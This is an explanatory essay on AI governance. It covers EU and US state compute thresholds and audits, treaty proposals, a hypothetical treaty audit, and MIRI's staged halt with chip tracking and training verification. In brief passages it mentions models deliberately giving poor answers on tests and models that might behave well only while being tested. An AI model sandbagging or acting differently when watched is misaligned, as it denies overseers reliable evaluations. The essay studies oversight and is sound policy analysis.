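The European Union's AI Act binds companies directly, wherever they are based, if they offer their models in the EU. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties fall on models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it, is above 10²⁵. Engineers often estimate this figure as

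training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and falls below the threshold. One with 400 billion parameters and the same text needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ and is above it.

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that its model has crossed or will cross the threshold. It must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Under the Act, the Commission's enforcement powers were to begin on 2 August 2026, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to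 withdraw the model. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

This is closer to an inspection system than anything in the AI treaty, but the Act does not require every developer to have regular outside audits. Most leading Western developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that calls for independent evaluation in many cases, though Meta refused. The Act also excludes models used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

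A compute threshold is easy to apply because developers know roughly how much computing they have bought. But Bengio and colleagues point out that improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its main training, or from letting it compute for longer before it answers. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ greatly in what they can do. The Commission can partly address this by designating a model below the threshold if it judges the model to be as capable as those above it.

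### Audits arrive through the American states

Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the most capable AI models, so the first binding American rules have come from the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring annual outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A draft of the bill that became California law in 2025 would have required audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement.

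| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | Reporting required |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

California's law covers developers that have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model, ten times the EU's figure. The 400-billion-parameter model in the example above would therefore be subject to the EU's strictest duties but to none under California's law. California's full duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York uses the same revenue figure and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

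Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large AI developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits will begin before governments have opened negotiations on a treaty to require them. In aviation, by contrast, binding international standards came decades before audits.

The states could move first because they didn't need anyone else's consent. Outside China, many of the companies that train the most capable models are American, and few would give up customers in a large state to avoid an audit. State laws can also influence companies elsewhere, since a developer that has written one safety framework is likely to use it everywhere.

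The Illinois audits may be weaker than they sound. California requires a company to publish its own framework and follow it, but does not set an acceptable level of risk. If Illinois auditors check each company against a framework of that kind, a company with vague promises could pass more easily than one with strict promises. Outsiders can at least compare the published frameworks, which might embarrass a company with an obviously weak one.

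The state laws also depend on federal politics. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and Congress could override them. China would have little reason to accept an audit that an American company had paid for, just as the American government would not rely on a Chinese company's own auditor. An audit could serve as verification between countries only if both had agreed on the rules and trusted the auditors. Domestic audits can still help create the methods and the profession, as the chemical industry's trial inspections did for the OPCW.

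### Doubling times and diplomatic calendars

METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long each task takes skilled people. A model's result is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In March 2025 the best result was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

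METR estimates that the length doubles about every 3.6 months. The UN panel had cited a range of four to seven months in July, so its figure was out of date within five months. If the length keeps doubling at METR's rate, then after *t* months it will have grown by a factor of

2^(t ÷ 3.6)

or about tenfold in a year.

| Step in law or diplomacy | Months | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
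| First UN dialogue on AI to the second | 10 | 7-fold |
| Montreal Protocol, adoption to entry into force | 15½ | 20-fold |
| Illinois law, signature to the first year of audits | About 18 | 32-fold |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, opening for signature to entry into force | 20 | 47-fold |

The larger numbers are not forecasts. Shortages of energy or training data could slow progress, or AI could speed it up by doing more of the research. METR's tasks are largely software work, and a model that fails half the time still needs supervision. Longer tasks are not necessarily more dangerous. But even if task length doubled only every seven months, the slow end of the UN panel's range, it would nearly triple between the two UN dialogues.

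A treaty that named particular models or fixed a list of dangerous abilities would probably be out of date before it took effect. The ozone treaty dealt with a milder version of this problem by letting its parties tighten existing limits without a new round of ratification. Some AI laws already allow something similar. The European Commission can change the EU's compute threshold without rewriting the AI Act, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. California's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions in the state's law every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.

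## Proposals to build AI oversight step by step

Researchers began drafting international agreements on AI in 2023, but governments have yet to open talks on a treaty that would limit the largest models. Scholefield and colleagues reviewed the drafts in March 2025 and then proposed their own treaty, under which companies could keep training large models unless public testers judged a particular model too dangerous. Their review covers misuse and malfunction, including loss of control, but not job losses and inequality, which the drafts would do little about.

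### Five processes

Governments could work simultaneously on all five processes that Scholefield and colleagues describe, from scientific consensus to incentives, and some of this work has begun.

Pouget and Dennis recommend building consensus through several reports by different groups of experts, since states have different priorities. They also wanted the UN panel to cover the benefits of AI so that more governments would take part, and the panel's first report covered them. A joint committee of two established international bodies, the ISO and the IEC, already works on AI standards. Kristina Fort argues that AI safety institutes could write standards faster, though governments and companies might see the institutes as less legitimate authors.

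Auditors examine the models a company has declared, but verification also requires finding undeclared ones. Chip makers and sellers would report who buys AI chips. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, would identify their customers much as banks do and report how much computing power each uses. Governments could also look for undeclared data centres by checking satellite and infrared images, electricity use, customs records and payments.

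Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible of these methods, followed by remote sensing and then inspections. They put monitoring devices inside chips last, because the technology needs more research and owners might have to replace or refit older chips. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes a halt that would depend on tracking chips.

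Checking AI training is probably easier than checking biological work. An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and places the largest AI computing clusters somewhere between biotechnology and activities that are easier to check. Inspectors can find thousands of advanced chips in one building, even if they cannot tell from the outside what the chips are being used for.

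The possible incentives are a joint research programme, a share of AI's benefits, and trade. Scholefield and colleagues think the last two are the most promising. Sharing technology would mainly attract countries that do not build leading models, but Claire Dennis and colleagues suggest it could also appeal to countries that do, because their companies would gain customers.

### How large a model has to be

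Most of the drafts use training compute to decide which models to regulate, and most set the threshold lower than existing laws do. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, sets the lowest threshold. Tolga Bilge, Robert Trager and colleagues, and the campaign group PauseAI proposed higher thresholds.

| Proposal or law | Threshold (FLOP) | Chips needed to reach it in 12 days | What applies above it |
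|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10²¹ | 1 | Safeguards such as security rules and outside audits |
| Bilge | 10²³ | 100 | Only a joint international laboratory may develop the model |
| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | The developer needs a licence |
| PauseAI | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Further development depends on test results |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | 10,000 | Testing, risk reduction and incident reports |
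| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | 100,000 | A published safety framework and incident reports |

The third column assumes that each chip carries out 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would reach the lowest threshold, 10²¹ operations, in about 12 days. A regulator enforcing that threshold would therefore have to watch universities and small firms as well as the leading developers. GPT-3, a language model from 2020 that nobody now considers dangerous, took about 300 times as many operations as the lowest threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁵, a regulator would have far fewer data centres to watch, but it could miss a smaller model that became dangerous through later refinement.

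The right figure also changes as researchers learn to train models more efficiently. If better methods halve the computing a model needs every eight months, the amount needed after *t* months is

compute needed = original compute × 2^(−t ÷ 8)

After two years, a developer could match a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP using only 1.25 × 10²⁴, and a fixed threshold of 10²⁵ would not cover the new model. Miotti and Wasil propose that governments meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a review may be necessary every couple of months, which is too often for diplomats. Some researchers would add other measures, such as the amount of training data or a model's expected abilities, but these are harder to measure than the number of chips.

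Several drafts have a second, higher threshold. Miotti and Wasil would forbid companies and governments from exceeding it, and in related work they propose that only a multinational consortium develop models above 10²⁴ FLOP. Bilge would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, even by the joint laboratory.

Any large project outside the joint laboratory would be an obvious violation, as it would have been under the American plan of 1946 for nuclear work. Scholefield and colleagues still propose no exemption for an international laboratory. That seems right, because scientists working for several governments could also lose control of a model.

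### The conditional treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, the non-profit where Scholefield and Barten work, outlined its treaty in TIME in late 2024. Member states, including at least the United States and China, would agree to halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to loss of control. Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others had recommended if-then commitments in *Science* earlier that year, and the treaty would make such a commitment a duty of states.

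The 2025 version adds a compute threshold. Safety institutes would set and revise it and decide how to calculate it. They or other public bodies would test every model above the threshold during training, at intervals the institutes approved. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to make sure development paused. Ideally, the treaty would cover military models as well as civilian ones.

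This would give the institutes more power than earlier scientific panels, such as those on ozone and radiation, which leave others to set the limits. The same officials would measure a danger and decide how much of it is acceptable, which is partly a political judgement. Legislatures may be reluctant to hand over that decision, but governments could hardly vote on it every few months. As a compromise, governments could fix the acceptable level of risk in the treaty and let the institutes adjust the compute threshold.

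The TIME article argues that the institutes would be independent of AI companies because they are public. But the institutes would still answer to governments, which want domestic companies to win. A minister could press an institute to approve a favored company's model or test it less thoroughly.

### One model under the treaty

Suppose an American company plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of training text. By the usual estimate, it will need

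6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The institutes have set the threshold at 10²⁵, so the company knows before it starts that the treaty will apply. It rents 10,000 chips of the kind assumed in the table, which will pass the threshold on day 12 and finish on about day 69. The cloud company checks the customer's identity and reports its computing use to the government, which would make a project of this size hard to keep secret.

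Private auditors visit the company before training starts. One firm tests whether intruders could steal the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Another reads the company's emergency plans and asks employees what happens when someone reports a problem.

The American institute tests the model after every 10²⁵ FLOP, or about every 12 days. It finds nothing alarming in the first two rounds. In the third, on about day 35, the model discovers a previously unknown flaw in software that power companies use and writes a program to exploit it. The company says the finished product will refuse such requests. But the testers retrain the model slightly and the refusals disappear. The security auditors have already found that a skilled intruder could copy the weights, and a thief could remove the refusals in the same way. The institute concludes that the risk is unacceptable.

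The American government orders a pause. The company keeps the half-trained model and can use its chips for other work during the pause. Figures for total computing therefore would not prove that training had stopped, and inspectors might have to visit the data centre. The company strengthens its security and submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is below the limit. If the institute accepts it, training resumes where it left off.

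The hardest case is a government that refuses to order the pause. Scholefield and colleagues give states the "ultimate responsibility" for enforcement but propose no penalty for a state that fails to enforce the pause. Other members could restrict trade with that country, but they would have to agree to do so after the violation had begun. A rival government could also doubt that the American institute was telling the truth about its tests.

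The same model would be illegal under Bilge's treaty, since it exceeds his absolute limit. It would fall below California's threshold.

### Who would examine what

Merlin Stein and colleagues would divide the work between private and public auditors according to how high the risk is, how many audits are needed, and how sensitive the information is.

| What the auditors examine | Who does it | Access |
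|---|---|---|
| Performance on standard tests | Accredited private firms | Ordinary use: they ask questions and read the answers |
| Dangerous abilities | Public bodies with security clearance | Up to full access to the weights and internal calculations, with the right to retrain the model |
| Protection against theft and sabotage | Accredited private firms under public oversight | Security systems and buildings |
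| Risk management and safety culture | Accredited private firms under public oversight | Documents, procedures and interviews with staff |

Developers know their models best and say they can get better performance out of them in tests than outsiders can. But they have little reason to look hard for abilities that would delay a product. Stephen Casper and Carson Ezell argue that auditors who can only ask a model questions cannot audit it rigorously, because they cannot see how it produces its answers or what it would do after retraining.

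Security and governance audits could begin soonest, since other dangerous industries already have them. The IAEA, for example, sends teams to nuclear plants to read procedures and interview employees about their attitudes to safety. Such audits can reveal a careless company but are much less useful for judging whether a particular model is dangerous. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark expect competition among private auditors to produce better methods. Because competition could also lead to more lenient methods, an accreditation body would need the power to expel any auditor that missed obvious problems.

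Another difficulty is that a safety institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, because governments and companies will not want foreign officials handling the weights. Institutes would then have to accept one another's results. This would ease the conflict between openness and secrecy that Coe and Vaynman describe, but only if each government trusted the others' testers.

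In 2024, the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Scholefield and colleagues cite this as evidence that public audits and information sharing can work. But the tests were voluntary, and the two countries are close allies. An American institute and a Chinese one would have far less reason to believe each other. An international team could audit the institutes themselves, much as ICAO audits aviation regulators, which in turn oversee the airlines. For example, the team could give both institutes the same test model with a hidden flaw and check whether each one finds it.

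### When tests cannot certify safety

The British institute has said that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's score considerably, and nobody can list every way a model might cause harm. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting the model to use it, but it is much harder to show that a model lacks one.

Very low risks are also hard to measure by testing. The TIME article suggests allowing a model if its developer can show that the risk of loss of control is below, say, 0.002 percent a year, or 1 in 50,000. Suppose each test could reproduce a whole year of real use. If *n* independent tests produce no failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To get below 1 in 50,000 they would need

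3 × 50,000 = 150,000

tests without a single failure. No laboratory could run them, and a model that recognised the tests might behave well in all of them and badly afterwards. A developer would therefore have to support such a figure with an understanding of how the model works, which researchers do not yet have.

The figure of 1 in 50,000 a year is also questionable. TIME describes it as the risk that people accept for nuclear reactors, but the American regulator's goal for damage to a reactor's core, which Scholefield and colleagues cite, is 1 in 10,000 a year, and core damage may not kill anyone. If loss of control meant human extinction, a yearly risk of 1 in 50,000 would equal an average of about 165,000 deaths a year, and several models could each carry that risk. A limit for AI would need to be much stricter than one borrowed from reactors.

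Luca Righetti would keep the burden of proof on regulators but give them more convincing tests. A model that can answer biology questions may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. He suggests first identifying what evidence would persuade policymakers to intervene, such as a controlled trial of whether untrained people get further with the model's help, and then designing a practical version of that test. He also thinks a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect. This now seems too optimistic, because models have reasoned about deliberately giving poor answers.

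Miotti and Wasil would require developers to provide positive evidence that their models are safe, as regulators do in other high-risk industries. Ideally, developers would explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Miotti and Wasil admit that nobody can do this yet and would accept broader risk assessments for now.

Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence about a model is inconclusive. The model can go ahead if regulators have to prove it is dangerous, but not if developers have to prove it is safe. As long as no developer can prove this, the stricter rule turns the treaty into a ban on large models. Supporters of that rule should say so openly, because a government may be accepting a moratorium when it thinks it is accepting inspections.

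AI scientists, including several from China and the West, suggested a middle course in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024). Models below an early-warning level of ability would need only limited tests. Above it, governments could require independent experts to approve a safety case before further training or release. The case would have to be quantitative and convince the scientific community. Independent auditors would have access to the developer's staff, systems and records, and monitoring would continue after release. Software could also check that the safety case's assumptions still held, and safely shut the model down if someone used it outside the conditions it was designed for.

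Early safety cases can argue that a model is unable to do serious harm. The British institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. The argument no longer works for the leading models, whose agents broke into real companies in 2026. The developers of these models have to show that safeguards will work, which is harder. Marie Buhl and colleagues hope that mathematical proofs will eventually provide stronger evidence.

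Imperfect audits are still useful. In the imagined case above, the testers needed to find only one serious danger to justify a pause. But governments should not treat an audit that finds no danger as a certificate of safety, especially if companies could use it to escape liability.

### Three other routes

Some researchers would begin with a wider agreement, with trade, or with the bodies that already exist.

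| Route | First step | When duties become binding | Auditor | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Agree on a compute threshold | When the treaty enters into force | Public institutes for models; private firms for security and governance | The state orders a pause; none set for the state |
| Framework convention | Agree on aims and institutions | At entry into force, with detailed duties in each protocol | An international agency monitors the safety protocol | Depends on the protocol; a separate body settles disputes |
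| Certification of states | An international body sets standards | When a state puts them into its own law | The international body examines states | Loss of trade in AI products |
| Existing bodies | Declarations and shared norms | Only if governments later agree on a treaty | No common auditor | Mainly embarrassment |

Villalobos and Maas prefer a framework convention because separate treaties on different AI problems could conflict. A convention can also set firm duties where governments and scientists are ready for them and looser ones elsewhere. In *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues (2024) list nine possible protocols, on subjects from military AI to profit sharing. They would start with one on public safety, which would sort AI systems into four levels of risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, and riskier ones would need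 a licence under common standards. Only a joint laboratory could build very high-risk systems. Nobody could build extreme-risk systems until adequate safety measures existed.

A council would make political decisions on the advice of a separate scientific commission, so the people who assess risks would not also set policy. An agency would write standards and monitor states.

Promising to share AI's benefits could help persuade countries without large AI companies to join. Cass-Beggs and colleagues note that people promise money more readily before they have earned it. One proposal they cite would have companies donate all profits above a certain level, such as 1 percent of world output. That is more than $1 trillion a year, well above what any AI company has earned, so signing now would cost a company nothing, though holding it to the promise later would be much harder.

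Delay is the main weakness of a framework convention. The first ozone protocol took effect less than four years after governments adopted the ozone convention, but the Kyoto Protocol took effect almost thirteen years after they adopted the climate convention. Cass-Beggs and colleagues want governments to adopt the AI convention and its first protocols as soon as possible. A core group of states could accept the safety protocol without waiting for universal agreement, but the group would need to include the countries where companies train the largest models.

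Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organisation, modelled on other standards bodies, that would set standards and certify states. A state would write the standards into its law and license companies that train large models. Cloud companies could refuse customers without a licence. To keep its certificate, the state would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified states. The plan covers only civilian AI, which avoids the most secret systems but lets a government exempt a dangerous project by calling it military.

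Trade rules helped bring countries into the ozone treaty, and Trager and colleagues also rely on Hoffman's finding that treaties with enforcement work better. The threat of trade restrictions would be strong if the United States and China were both members. If the United States stayed out, members would cut themselves off from many of the best models and most of the world's largest computing clusters, and they might abandon the rule before the United States agreed to join. Customs officers also cannot block a model that anyone can download.

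Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick doubt that governments can negotiate such a treaty soon, because the United States, China and the EU compete and regulate AI differently, and ratification is slow. They expect different groups of states to work through different bodies, including the UN, the G7 and the safety institutes, and to agree on voluntary principles that might lead to binding rules later. Huw Roberts and colleagues would add an informal expert group to identify common goals and help these bodies share information.

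Governments have mostly taken a step-by-step approach so far. Klein and Patrick, and Roberts and colleagues, point to climate change, where treaties, scientific bodies and smaller groups of states share the work. But that arrangement has produced much more reporting than enforcement. A gradual approach makes sense for developing what a later treaty would need anyway, such as common tests and accredited auditors, but governments could easily mistake these for limits on what companies build.

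### Autumn 2026

Lawyers and diplomats took up AI oversight in the autumn of 2026. Harold Koh, a former Legal Adviser to the US State Department, and Beatrice Walton argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that warnings from the heads of technology companies demand urgent international legal action (Koh and Walton, 2026). But company leaders can sincerely warn of a danger and still lobby against a particular rule, as DuPont did over deep cuts in CFCs. Lawmakers should therefore ask which limits the companies would accept.

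Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the OPCW, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) that the world has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. The OPCW's record only partly supports this argument, because its inspectors could not reach the chemical weapons that Syria had hidden.

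The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly addressed the rivalry between the United States and China directly. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026), they argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each country. This depends on how dangerous each government thinks racing is. Suppose a country values mutual restraint at 50 and a clear lead at 100, and racing alone carries a chance *p* of a disaster that would cost it 500. If the other country holds back, racing pays only when

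100 − 500 × *p* > 50

that is, when *p* is below 10 percent. A government that puts the risk at 20 percent should hold back too, while one that puts it at 2 percent should race. Experts disagree widely about the risk, so two rational governments could reach opposite conclusions.

Even a government that fears disaster may race if it believes the other side is already racing, so restraint also requires each side to see what the other is doing. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly argue that states can limit the development and release of advanced AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. Verifying large training runs looks achievable if both countries admit inspectors to their data centres. Independent audits of what a model can do are much less certain, for the reasons the British institute gives.

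Peter Salib, another law professor, thinks China will need more persuasion. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a slowdown that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States must be ready to threaten to hold China back. American chip controls give that threat some force. But China could also see them as proof that the United States wants to stay ahead, much as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. A deal would have to specify what China gets when the pressure ends.

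In September 2025, more than 200 public figures called for international "red lines" on AI. According to Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis*, they proposed that governments define the lines and scientists develop standards for checking compliance. Global forums might then endorse the lines by 2026, and a binding treaty could follow. With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not agreed on a list of red lines.

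Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) warns that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis. Scholefield and colleagues likewise think people may respond only to concrete harm, and they want to require companies to report incidents so that the public learns of smaller harms first. The IDAIS statement goes further and calls for national authorities to agree on an emergency plan, including warning signs that would trigger action.

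## The proposal for a staged halt to superintelligence

The conditional treaty would let companies train large models until a test found an unacceptable danger. Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, want governments to stop this training much earlier, because they doubt that anyone can tell in advance which model will be dangerous. In November 2025 they published a draft agreement of fifteen articles, with a commentary and possible stages for reaching it.

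The MIRI researchers want to delay artificial superintelligence, perhaps for decades. The term usually means AI much better than people at every mental task, but the draft defines it by the harm it could do, as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". The researchers expect today's training methods to produce systems whose goals nobody chose or can reliably correct. But they argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction, which many experts consider about right, would justify a halt.

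### What the agreement would ban

The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council and would at first be its only members. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that does the daily work. Other states could join the agreement but would have no vote unless the council admitted them as council members.

The researchers chose this arrangement because most advanced AI comes from the United States and China. They estimate that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that somebody else would catch up in a couple of years if both stopped. The two countries would therefore have to bring everyone else into the agreement or restrain them. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*,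 sets the same training limits but creates a council of 15 states that decides most matters by majority vote.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve the run in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Banned |

Before a training run in the monitored range, the developer would hand over its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and officials could order a pause if the model showed worrying behavior.

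The upper limit is lower than the amount of computation companies have already used to train models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. People could keep using these models, many of which anyone can download, but could not retrain them heavily. The technical body could allow larger runs for uses such as medicine or self-driving cars. In an emergency, it could also change a limit immediately for up to thirty days without the council's approval.

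The agreement would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, helps spread training across unmonitored sites, or improves AI chips. Officials would class each topic as "controlled", which means monitored, or "banned". The researchers say research bans are normally a bad idea but see no alternative here, because better methods would soon cancel out a limit on computing.

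### Six stages

Scher and his colleagues present one path to the agreement as a hypothetical scenario, not a recommendation. They do not list conditions for entering each stage, so the last column of this table is inferred from the measures.

| Stage | What it adds | What must already be in place |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | A US–China declaration; a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals, banks or elections; early chip tracking | Talks between the two leaders |
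| 2. Transparency | Secure channels between officials; confidential yearly reports on major AI systems and data centres; advance notice of large training runs | Each country's own count of its chips; an agreed size for "large" |
| 3. Commitments | Negotiations on the limits; trials of ways to monitor chips | Lists of data centres; working prototypes |
| 4. Agreement | All the limits take effect | An agreed text and tested monitoring |
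| 5. Preparation | Work on making superintelligence safe and on unemployment, misuse and concentrated power | A halt that holds |
| 6. Superintelligence | Governments put the solutions into practice | Solutions that experts trust |

The researchers say governments could take more substantial steps "as political will increases", but they name no event, date or test result that would trigger the next stage. They are most specific about the conditions for lifting the halt, which might include years of success in making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, agreement among experts that the methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single cautious project under worldwide monitoring.

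This order avoids the mistake of the Baruch Plan, which asked the Soviet Union to open its mines while the United States kept its bombs. In the MIRI plan, both countries disclose first and stop together. But nothing limits training in the first three stages, so companies could keep building stronger models while diplomats exchange lists. The researchers warn that the halt has to come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would also have to control how people run it. Setting a date for stage four, or a test result that would trigger it, would reduce this risk.

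The channel for AI incidents that the United States and China announced in September 2026 would fit in stage two. The "guardrails" that Trump and Xi discussed in November are still much vaguer than the declaration in stage one.

### Finding the chips

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: stopping anyone from acquiring computing power outside the control system, detecting any that is already outside it, and keeping any inside it from leaving. Detecting existing chips would have to come first, and the difficulty depends on how few chips a violator needs.

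The MIRI draft counts chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that can carry out about 10¹⁵ operations a second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose each sustains 4 × 10¹⁴. A thousand of them together perform

1,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

and reach the limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 29 days.

The researchers assume a less precise number format that lets the chips run faster, and get 11.7 days.

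| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at 4 × 10¹⁴ each | Time at the researchers' faster rate | Target for registering clusters of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 11.7 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 289 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 5 years | 2 years | Year 2 |

Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, would have to house them in a declared building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now.

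Governments would start by requiring owners to report their chips, then compare the reports with sales records from chip and server makers. An H100 draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. Satellites can detect the buildings, the waste heat and the power lines. Inspectors might also visit aluminium smelters, which use similar amounts of power, to make sure nobody had turned one into a data centre.

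A thousand chips need only 0.7 megawatts, so satellite images are much less useful for finding a cluster of that size. Authorities would depend more on sales records, interviews with technicians, payments to owners who hand chips in, and undercover purchases. The researchers estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Even the lower figure is a hundred times what the month-long run requires. The draft gives governments 120 days to locate and consolidate every covered cluster, but according to its appendix, the search for the smallest is expected to take two years.

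New chips are much easier to track. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) estimates that about three factories produce the main processors for AI chips. Inspectors could register each chip there and track it to a declared data centre. Owners would need approval to move chips, and broken chips would count as working until officials had certified their destruction. China's growing chip industry would need the same monitoring. Taiwan, which is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections, could make a similar arrangement for AI.

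### Checking what the chips do

Once the chips are in declared buildings, inspectors have to tell training from inference, which means running a finished model to answer users. One method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. During training, the groups must repeatedly share their updates to the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in two bytes, one exchange is

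70 × 10⁹ × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes.

Over a 25-gigabit-per-second link, this takes about 45 seconds, which would add 52 days of waiting to a run of 100,000 steps. An answer to a user is only a few kilobytes of text, so the link barely delays it.

Inspectors could also ask the operator for a log of everything the chips did and rerun some of the logged jobs on their own machines. If the operator falsified 100 of 10,000 logged jobs and inspectors reran 300 chosen at random, they would catch at least one false job about 95 percent of the time. The IAEA samples cans of plutonium on the same principle. But the log has to account for all the chips' time, because inspectors cannot rerun a job that the operator left out.

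Until such methods work reliably, the agreement would rely on cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and inspectors who stay on site. If these were not enough, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) assessed 20 hardware methods and found that the ones a treaty needs most are the least developed. Software can already recognise AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 percent accuracy when the cloud company cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work. Meters inside the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become common enough.

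| Task | Available now | Needs research |
|---|---|---|
| Finding chips | Sales records, satellite images, power data, site visits | Reliable ways to find small clusters |
| Monitoring use | Cloud billing records, cameras, resident inspectors, switching chips off | Tamper-resistant meters in chips; limits on connections that still work if training methods change |
| Checking research | Interviews, rewards for whistleblowers, resident auditors | AI systems that review code and resist tampering; dependable lie detection |

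Governments could therefore begin with existing tools if they accepted many foreign inspectors. Inspections would be slow and intrusive, and military data centres would be especially hard to inspect. The draft allows lighter access to sensitive sites, which protects secrets but gives a government an obvious place to cheat.

### Watching the researchers

Research is harder to check than training because it can be done without a dedicated facility. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers worked out around half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, using the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. No known method could find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that look good in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret project would eventually need more chips to test its ideas at scale, making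 it easier to detect.

Scher lists 28 possible measures. Foreign officials could interview researchers, with someone from the researchers' own government present to prevent abuse. Auditors could work permanently inside former AI companies, much as American regulators keep inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Employees who exposed a secret project could receive money, and asylum for themselves and their families. One model is an American programme for reporting financial fraud, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected with their help and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

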